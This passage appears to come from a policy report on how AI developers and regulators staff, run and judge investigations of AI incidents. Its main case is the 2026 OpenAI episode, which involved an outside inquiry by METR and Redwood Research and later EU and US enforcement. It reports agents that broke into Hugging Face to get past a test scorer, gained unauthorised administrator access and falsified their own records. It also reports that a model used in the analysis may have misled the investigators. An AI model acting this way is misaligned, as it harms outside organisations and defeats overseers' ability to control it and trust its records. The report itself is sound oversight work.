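Night cover adds a fixed cost. Keeping one person awake at a desk at all times takes about 728 hours a month, or 5.6 people. An on-call system is much cheaper because staff can sleep until a monitor pages them, but it only works for signals urgent enough to trigger a page, so staff might not see a newspaper story published on Friday evening until Monday.

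### Why the average is not enough

A team of 22 has 2,860 hours a month, only 60 more than it needs in an average month. A month with six full investigations takes 3,100 hours. If investigations arise independently at an average of five a month, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events, gives a 38 per cent chance that a month will have six or more and overload the team.

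With 29 people, the company could handle eight investigations in a month, and the chance of nine or more is about 7 per cent. The seven extra people would prevent most overloads, but they would have little to do in a quiet month.

The real risk is probably higher, because serious incidents tend to cluster. One flaw in a widely used tool can affect many agents at once, and news of an incident at one company prompts others to search their own logs. OpenAI dealt with the Hugging Face attack and the wiki messages in the same summer, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported another six disclosures on 16 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders kept the wiki incident hidden while they dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face attack.

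It is unclear whether a lack of staff contributed to that decision. OpenAI had handled Hugging Face as a security incident and regarded the wiki activity more as a research finding, so the two cases followed different procedures. A spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation. Still, if a company's leaders can concentrate on only one incident at a time, they will tend to neglect the one that nobody outside the company knows about. Appointing a separate lead for each incident, and someone else to divide the staff between the incidents, would reduce that risk.

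### Standing teams, reserves and outside contracts

Only a standing team works reliably for the first two days, because its members already have access to the logs and know the reporting rules and what normal behaviour looks like. But staffing the team for the worst month is expensive, and members who spend quiet months on other projects may gradually become unavailable.

Reserve staff normally do other jobs and join the team when it is overloaded. Anthropic showed in 2026 that a developer can move people on a large scale when it temporarily reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers into safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. Most of this happened before the July incidents and was meant to strengthen defences, so it does not show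 how quickly the same people could investigate a death. The effort began in early April and most teams did not meet their criteria until early summer, which is far too slow for a reporting deadline.

A reserve is therefore useful only if its members train beforehand. In the example above, seven reservists who each trained for two days a quarter would spend a total of about 112 hours a quarter on it, less than one person's working month. The company would get much of the benefit of a 29-person team for little more than the cost of 22. Research managers will resist lending their best people just before a launch, so the incident lead needs the authority to call them in without negotiating.

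Hiring outside investigators makes sense when the work requires rare skills or when the company should not judge itself. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to help check its understanding of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can bring experience from many earlier incidents, but they don't initially know the developer's systems, and someone inside has to find and hand over the records, as Anthropic's staff did for METR. Outside contracts are also least dependable in a crisis that affects several developers at once, because they may call the same firm in the same week.

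The sensible arrangement is a permanent team large enough for ordinary months, other staff trained to help in busy ones, and contracts signed in advance for skills the company rarely needs. A developer that relies mainly on outside contractors will struggle to write a good initial report, because it will spend most of the time before the deadline explaining its systems to them.

### What developers disclose about their capacity

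OpenAI discloses the most about procedure. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and response teams that determine the root cause, scope and impact of each incident. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company's EU provider, oversees systemic risk. The framework's sections on incident response and responsibility do not specify staff numbers, a budget or an amount of computing.

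OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, written after the attack, sets a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must respond and who may stop an experiment, notify affected parties or approve a restart.

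The 30-minute rule gives research managers a reason to pay for more capable incident responders. When staff had to justify stopping an experiment, a tired or inexperienced responder could easily let it run. If they must justify continuing it, a shortage of capable responders leads to paused experiments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* could strengthen that incentive. It proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a frontier training run continues. Its guidelines for that documentation cover investigations of misalignment incidents, so an unfinished investigation might hold up a training run.

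OpenAI has been much less specific about amounts. In August it said it had moved staff to security, safety and alignment and was using "significantly more compute" for monitoring, but gave no figures for either. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* refers to a 20 per cent increase in computing overhead during development. That figure concerns monitoring, which produces signals, and does not show how much OpenAI spends on investigating them.

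Outsiders can find it hard to confirm even that a team exists. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The dispute would have been much easier to settle if OpenAI had published a dated headcount for each safety function.

For several other companies, the best comparison is the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey of published policies, which predates the 2026 disclosures. The survey found no information on serious incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. These companies may still have had incident teams, and OpenAI told the institute that it had response leads and on-call rotations across several functions.

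Z.ai gave the most concrete answers to the institute's survey. It reported a written emergency plan with a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster, at least one full live drill in the previous year, and the ability to roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. These answers are self-reported and mostly concern stopping a harmful model, which a company could do well while still being slow to work out what the model had done.

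| Company | Disclosed about incident response | Disclosed about resources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Response plans, escalation rules, on-call rotations | Staff moved and computing increased, but no amounts |
| Anthropic | Accounts of particular reviews, with dates and numbers of transcripts | About 150 engineers reassigned temporarily, mainly for security; no size for an incident team |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | No serious incident reporting framework found in November 2025 | Nothing in the institute's comparison |
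| Z.ai | Emergency plan, incident commander, drill | 24-hour roster, but no headcount |

None of these disclosures would let an outsider work out whether a company can handle two serious incidents at once. Companies could publish a few figures without helping attackers, such as the number of full-time investigators, the median age of open cases and the longest time a signal waited for its first check. Waiting times would be more useful than budgets, since a company can spend a great deal on a team that still falls behind.

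### The burden on safety staff

Companies object that detailed incident duties take up the time of a small number of safety specialists, who could otherwise be preventing the next incident. This concern is reasonable. Under the Code, an incident that stays unresolved for 26 weeks requires an initial report, six updates and a final report. If each takes 20 hours and the investigation itself takes 300, reporting accounts for 160 of the 460 hours, or more than a third. The same event may also require separate reports to American states, with different forms and deadlines.

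The Code makes reporting somewhat less work. The level of detail in a report must suit the severity of the incident, so a signatory can keep updates short when little has changed, and it can combine several similar incidents in one report. Companies can also have technical writers, rather than safety researchers, draft updates from investigators' notes, although a specialist still has to check them. Regulators could help by accepting one another's forms.

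The objection is weaker when applied to the investigation itself, because a developer has to understand why its model broke into another company before it can stop it from happening again, whether or not an authority asks. OpenAI acknowledges that its response to the Hugging Face attack took substantial engineering effort and delayed frontier research at significant cost. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If that estimate is right, some earlier spending on detection and response could have prevented much larger spending later.

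The number of specialists is also less fixed than the objection assumes, because a company decides how many people work on safety and how many on products. Anthropic's reassignment of 150 engineers shows how large such a shift can be. But a product engineer cannot quickly replace someone who understands how training shapes a model's behaviour, so extra funding will relieve a shortage of triage staff sooner than a shortage of experts.

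OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry, citing the company's investigations of the Hugging Face attack and other misaligned activity. This is some evidence that a leading developer considers such standards affordable. But a large company may also benefit from rules that its smaller rivals find harder to meet.

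### Smaller firms

The Code makes allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises (fewer than 250 staff) and small mid-caps (fewer than 750), which must also stay below certain financial limits under EU definitions. Under Measure 8.1, one board member can take the main responsibility for overseeing systemic risk instead of a committee. The board can provide assurance by periodically assessing the company's processes itself, without an internal audit function. The model arrangement also requires only one executive to support and monitor risk management, and omits the express ban on that person running research or products.

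These allowances reduce the number of management posts a firm needs, but not the time its investigators need. Measure 8.2 and Commitment 9 contain no special rule for smaller firms, although the Code's recitals allow for exemptions from some reporting commitments. An exemption from reporting would not by itself remove the commitment to investigate. A small firm could also have a large incident to investigate, because the workload depends on how many people use the model and what it can do. For example, a company with 200 employees could have a model with 50 million users.

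The 22-person team can be a considerable expense for a firm just above the Act's computing threshold, though it would be a minor one for a developer that spends billions on computing. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 7 million hours to reach 10^25 operations, so at $2 an hour the training run would cost about $14 million. If each member of the team cost $400,000 a year, the team would cost $8.8 million a year, or 63 per cent of the cost of the run.

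A smaller firm with a tenth of the workload would need only about two investigators, but two people can't cover nights, holidays and every specialism. Several firms could share an on-call service and sign a joint contract with an outside investigator, which would fit the Code's recital on cooperation. Each firm would still need someone with access to its logs and authority to stop its model. The contract should set out who gets help first if two firms have incidents on the same day.

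## When outsiders investigate

Small firms hire outside investigators mainly for skills they lack. A large developer with skilled staff may need outsiders too, because its own investigators have a conflict of interest. They may have to criticise colleagues or reach a finding that delays a launch. The OpenAI employees who investigated the Hugging Face attack, for example, had to consider their colleagues' decision to let a test continue after an alert on 27 June. Even if they judged it fairly, the victims and the public had no records to check their conclusion against.

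Neither Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act nor Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice requires a developer to bring in outsiders after an incident. The technology newsletter Platformer describes OpenAI's decision to give outside researchers access as voluntary, and adds that no rule required the company to publish so much detail.

### Forensic firms, research groups and state investigators

The word "independent" can describe very different arrangements:

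| | Paid forensic firm | Independent research group | State accident investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The company | The company, by invitation | The law |
| Who pays | The company | Mostly donors; the company may provide computing | Taxpayers |
| Access to evidence | Set by contract | Whatever the company allows | A legal right to records and witnesses |
| Who decides what to publish | Usually the company | The group, subject to agreed redactions | The investigator |
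| Example | CrowdStrike at OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | The US National Transportation Safety Board |

A forensic firm often has the best access because its client can trust it to keep what it finds confidential. According to OpenAI's technical report, CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings and helped identify changes to OpenAI's technology, policies and procedures. But OpenAI's public summary does not separate CrowdStrike's conclusions from OpenAI's own, so readers can't tell what the firm checked or whether it disagreed with anything.

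Lawsuits give companies a reason to keep such work private. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing the bank a forensic firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had arranged the work. A company that expects to be sued may therefore want its forensic firm to write down as little as possible.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, conducted the best-documented outside investigation of an AI incident so far. Two METR staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August 2026. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

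According to METR, the outside investigators agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigation was meant to cover 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later.

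All other questions were out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

The original plan allowed only two days on site. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and the evidence improved greatly each time:

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What METR concluded about the data |
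|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 280 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions; the full set of agents' messages arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A minority of the relevant activity, which OpenAI later put at roughly 30 per cent |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90 per cent of activity on the agents' main message board |

The team found the gap by drawing 100 messages at random and searching its transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, confirmed that most of the activity was missing, and offered a fuller set of transcripts. The team learned only on its third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of their records. If the inquiry had ended on 31 July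 as planned, its report would have omitted the falsification.

The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to request each dataset, and they could not run the main model involved in the attack. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of data but offered to continue without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI initially chose that option because assembling the data would have taken substantial extra time.

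METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $22,000 per investigator for each day on site. Most of the cost came from the volume of evidence, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. OpenAI eventually let the team process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit.

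The team did most of this analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. Checking a sample with another developer's model would have reduced this risk. OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor, but running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that.

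Even with this help, the team was short of time. It ran twelve automated searches across the transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. It did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them, including the search for attempts to evade security monitoring.

### OpenAI's control over the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other non-public information. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They sent OpenAI their first draft on 1 August and received its last redactions on 24 August.

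Some of the redactions limited what readers can check. The private version included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators therefore paraphrased some of the rest. They also stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

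That statement is useful because without it a reader could not tell a harmless redaction from one that hid a major finding. But it depends on the investigators' judgement of what was important. Giving a regulator an unredacted copy would be a stronger safeguard, because the regulator could check the redactions without making trade secrets public.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It says this pressure influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

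### What the outsiders added

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) credits the outside team with new details about the agents' message board, including how many agents had used it and how many had joined the attack. OpenAI's summary, published the same day, includes neither figure and does not mention the falsified records.

It is less clear that the outside team alone identified the agents' motive. OpenAI and METR both wrote on 26 August that agents had wanted to get past the test's automated scorer. OpenAI acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its own analysis, so the public record doesn't show who reached this explanation first. The accounts also differ in emphasis, with OpenAI calling looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident and METR putting getting past the scorer first.

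In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's technical report mostly confirmed known facts and lacked self-reflection about the company's decisions and safety culture. He was far more impressed by the outsiders' report, but its agreed scope prevented it from filling that gap.

### Was the inquiry independent?

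Critics argued that no other industry would call this arrangement independent. OpenAI supplied the data and could veto the questions and dates, delete passages, and decline to invite the same people next time. The critics also thought the team was too small and its remit too narrow. TechSpot reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on 9 September with questions, including some about restrictions on independent investigators. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of the House of Representatives complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs.

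OpenAI has explained some of the limits. It attributed redactions to intellectual property, and some of the missing data to the time and computing required. It had also withdrawn the main model from its own researchers. But it does not appear to have publicly answered the charge that these terms prevented real independence.

The critics are right that OpenAI had too much control, but this does not show that the findings are wrong. A company seeking a favourable report would have had little reason to confirm that its data were incomplete and then supply four times as many transcripts. The free computing is a weak reason to suspect bias, because the investigators used it only for the inquiry. Their dependence on future access is a much stronger reason, and METR concedes that it had some effect.

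The narrow scope limited the outside account more than the redactions did. The alert of 27 June falls within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covers why staff let the test continue. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but most of what it knows about the company's decisions comes from OpenAI. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

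The scope also weakened some of the evidence the team did examine. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator access to a cluster running the software that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but it could not check what the agents did after 13 July, which was out of scope. Investigators should therefore be able to look outside the agreed dates when they need to check whether records are genuine.

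### METR's proposal

METR published a more ambitious plan on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would systematically log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

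An investigation would first establish what happened, including whether the agents deceived people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would remove it. The inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this:

| What METR's plan calls for | What the team had at OpenAI |
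|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct incidents | Nearly complete transcripts for one week, after three visits |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| An assessment of the developer's remedies | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

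For the deepest investigations, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. This could show that particular training tasks taught a model to cheat, which transcripts of the incident alone cannot. Retraining a whole frontier model would be extremely expensive, so investigators would probably have to repeat only a late stage of training or use a smaller model.

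A developer could not investigate every incident this thoroughly. In a report published in May 2026, METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If each had received an inquiry as large as the one at OpenAI, computing alone would have cost about $17.6 million, and the on-site work would have taken 792 person-days, or about three and a half years for one person.

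Somebody therefore has to choose the worst cases, and METR's plan is weakest if the developer does. A fixed rule would be better, such as having outsiders investigate every incident in which an agent gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, along with a random sample of the rest.

Suitable investigators are also scarce. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and provides technical support to the AI Office. This work gives it rare experience, but also ties to the companies it may investigate and to one of their regulators. Funding several such groups would make it easier to choose one with no recent connection to the developer, and would make each group less dependent on any one company's goodwill.

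### What aviation does differently

Aviation investigators don't need an airline's permission to investigate. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter a crash site, inspect records and issue subpoenas. A 2010 EU regulation gives national investigators immediate access to the wreckage and the flight recorders. The investigators also decide which questions to pursue, so an airline cannot exclude its maintenance or management from the inquiry.

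Outside investigators still depend on the companies for expertise. The US National Transportation Safety Board lets manufacturers and airlines join its investigations as parties because their engineers know the aircraft best, but it does not accept lawyers or insurers as their representatives. In the late 1990s it asked RAND, a research institute, to review this arrangement, and RAND warned that companies facing lawsuits might try to influence the findings. A government investigator of AI incidents would run the same risk.

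The main difference between the aviation and OpenAI investigations is who controls publication. In June 2024 the NTSB stopped sharing information with Boeing about its investigation of a 737 MAX panel blowout, after Boeing gave journalists details the agency had not released. OpenAI decided which non-public details the investigators could release. It also commented on drafts, as aviation investigators commonly let companies do before publication, but its power to delete passages was unusual.

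Aviation also has better rules on evidence. Airliners must carry crash-resistant recorders, which capture the most important data before anyone knows there will be an accident. But the voice recorder on the 737 MAX kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time. The United States has since required 25-hour recorders on new airliners. Developers have no comparable standard for what an AI agent's logs must contain.

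### Investigating without assigning blame

Under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, accident investigations exist to prevent future accidents, not to determine blame or liability. US law supports this by barring the NTSB's final reports from use in lawsuits for damages. Victims who sue must prove fault without them, though they can use the investigators' factual findings.

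The Code of Practice goes a small way in this direction by recognising that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A report like METR's has no special protection. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the attack on 29 September, alleging a breach of California's computer-access law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even the NTSB's protection would not cover such a case, because the group is seeking a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, rather than damages.

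Some legislators want more liability. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, the chairman, Josh Hawley, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". Aviation shows that companies can be held liable even when investigations do not assign blame, as long as one body investigates and another decides liability. If developers expect an investigator's conclusions to become the main evidence against them, they will let their lawyers decide what staff may say.

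### Where the comparison with aviation fails

A plane crash is hard to hide, but the developer may be the only one who knows that an AI agent has escaped from a test. A state investigator could not begin until somebody detected the incident and reported it, so its legal powers would achieve little without good monitoring and a broad duty to report.

The remedies are also less certain. If investigators find a cracked bolt, every airline with that aircraft can inspect the same bolt. A model has no obvious equivalent, because a tendency to cheat may come from a combination of many training tasks. Aviation investigators normally publish a preliminary report within 30 days and aim for a final one within a year, but developers replace models so quickly that a model may be out of use by then. METR's team published 28 days after agreeing terms and called its answers preliminary, so its report is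 closer to a preliminary aviation report than to a final one.

Many AI incidents will involve crime as well as accident. If a crash appears intentional, the FBI can take over the lead from the NTSB. An AI investigator would face this much more often, for example when a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital. It would need a way to study the model's failure without disrupting the police inquiry. Its reports would also need more redactions than a crash report, because a full description of how an agent broke into a system could help others do the same.

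A closer precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that examined major cyberattacks for the US government from 2022. It could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on voluntary cooperation. Its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service still revealed that Microsoft had published a probable cause for the attack, later admitted to the board that this account was inaccurate, and did not correct it publicly until the board was finishing its work. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025. Voluntary cooperation can therefore produce valuable findings, but a board that exists only by executive decision is easy to abolish.

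### Proposals for a state investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to the news site Common Dreams. Congress has meanwhile started its own inquiries. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Hawley opened an investigation in September and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) argues that Congress should examine systemic failures with a view to regulation.

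Congressional committees can compel testimony, but they are poorly equipped to analyse a thousand long transcripts, and they don't always use their powers. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to the September hearing. METR's president, Chris Painter, did appear, and argued that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

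A specialist agency would be better suited to the work, but it would need more than the NTSB's legal powers. It would need its own computing, secure machines for rerunning a developer's model, and analysis tools that the developer had not built. Those tools would not have to be as capable as the model under investigation, but the agency would have to test them on transcripts its own staff had already read closely. It could start by hiring a few dozen specialists and borrowing others from research groups, as long as nobody investigated a recent employer.

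## How regulators judge an investigation

No authority yet investigates AI incidents the way aviation agencies investigate crashes. The European Commission's AI Office comes closest, because since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand developers' records, test their models and impose fines. American state authorities depend much more on what developers report. Neither the AI Act nor the state laws define what makes an investigation adequate, so regulators will have to develop their own standard.

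### What the AI Office can do

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with the company and reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

The request for information is the most useful formal power for judging an investigation, because timelines, logs and closed-case files are all documents. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine. The Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

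The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows it to request access to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model. This can include every level of access the company's employees have. The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. With this access, evaluators could rerun a model in ways that METR could not at OpenAI, if the Act covers the model and the company still has a working copy.

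The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work. It must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months and any earlier evaluations they did for the Commission. METR's recent ties to developers would therefore count against it but not automatically exclude it.

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff. The implementing regulation has no procedure for interviews or for searching offices, so the Commission may find it difficult to question an engineer whose employer objects. In July it announced another way to hear from employees, a confidential whistleblower tool, along with a channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*,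 2026). Both matter because nearly all the other evidence comes from the company under scrutiny.

The strongest powers affect a company's access to the EU market. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage. These powers would have little effect on the research model at the centre of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had never put it on the market.

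The Act also makes it hard to order a company to redo a poor investigation. As adopted in 2024, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the incident duties. The Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about it. In most cases, therefore, the threat of a fine is the more realistic way to get a company to reopen an investigation.

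The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful investigation that fails to find the cause should not lead to a fine.

### What the American authorities can do

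| Authority | Receives incident reports | Can demand evidence | Can test the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes | Not under SB 53, though the Attorney General can | No |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 | Possibly, through future regulations | No express power |
| Illinois authority | From January 2027 | Unclear | Unclear |

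California's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives reports, including from the public. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law does not authorise the office to demand logs or test a model. When its officials decided in August that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, they had no power under SB 53 to check OpenAI's account.

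Only California's Attorney General can enforce the law, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General can use the state's general subpoena powers to collect evidence before suing. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

New York's office could become more powerful because it can issue regulations requiring developers to provide information after an incident. Until it issues them, it will also depend mostly on reports. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

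Nobody will know how far Illinois's authority can look behind a report until the law is in use.

American fines are small compared with the cost of investigating. The 22-person team in the earlier example would cost $8.8 million a year, so a developer that thought only about fines might choose to pay one instead of investigating. But developers would probably worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits from victims.

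### The first enforcement test

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler notes that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complex than the title suggested, and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told Euractiv that the requests covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. She added that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. A company that received no request has therefore not necessarily satisfied the Office.

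On 9 October the Commission's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent its requests, according to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

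The Commission does not appear to have published its reasons for that judgement, but its later questions suggest what was missing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November report that the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

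If those questions reflect gaps in the original documents, the companies may have described particular incidents without showing how common such incidents were or whether the fixes had worked. Even a detailed account of one attack can omit both. But "insufficient" described documents the companies had volunteered, and was not a finding that they had investigated badly or broken the law.

The dates of the requests are also uncertain. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about the hacks to October. But the topics Virkkunen listed in a speech on 14 October (security, external evaluation and monitoring of use) closely match those of the August requests. The Commission may have sent general questions in August and specific ones later.

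On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers internal research. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc.

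### What formal proceedings would change

The Commission does not need to open proceedings to request documents or evaluate a model. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, opening them starts the process that can end in a fine:

1. The Commission opens proceedings and continues to gather evidence.
2. It sends the company its preliminary findings.
3. The company can see the evidence, subject to protection for other parties' secrets, and has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages.
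4. The Commission closes the case or issues a decision, which may include a fine.

The Commission can reopen a closed case if its decision was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the five years, but the total normally can't exceed ten years.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore argue that a fine for anything earlier would be retroactive. The Commission could reply that the duties had applied since August 2025. A fine would be easier to defend if the Commission based it on failures that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment or a poor investigation. How well the companies investigated could therefore matter more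 to the outcome than the attacks themselves.

### A checklist for judging an investigation

The seven measures below are a proposal for judging an investigation. The AI Act uses none of them as a test, but the Code of Practice already requires companies that have signed it to provide some of the evidence.

| Measure | Evidence to request | Already in the Act or Code | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|---|
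| Time from event to detection | Log timestamps, first alert, first staff message about it | Code: start and end dates in each report | Tracking the delay across all incidents |
| Share of incidents first found by outsiders | Complaints, victims' emails, police letters | Code: reviewing outside sources and helping third parties to report | Calculating the share |
| Reasons for closed cases | Case files the regulator selects at random | Code: records of key risk management decisions | A written reason for every closure |
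| Completeness of logs | Samples compared with records someone else holds | Act: keeping track of relevant information. Code: keeping incident documentation for five years | A measured rate of completeness |
| Rival causes tested | Dated list of explanations, results of reruns | Code: a root cause analysis | Tests that could have disproved the preferred explanation |
| Independence of staff | Reporting lines, bonus rules, overruled decisions | Code: clear responsibility for managing risk | Agreement from an executive outside research and product before a case closes |
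| Fixes verified | Test results before and after the fix, later monitoring | Code: corrective measures before an incident counts as resolved | Testing by people who did not design the fix |

Every one of these measures can mislead, sometimes by making a careful company look worse than a careless one.

**Time to detection** covers only detected incidents. Suppose a company finds four incidents after one, two, three and four days, an average of 2.5 days. It then searches its old logs and finds two more, which happened 70 and 90 days earlier. The average rises to about 28 days, although the company now knows about more incidents. Anthropic found the false police tip in Philadelphia through such a search, 72 days after the event. Regulators should record the results of these searches separately, or companies will have a reason not to do them.

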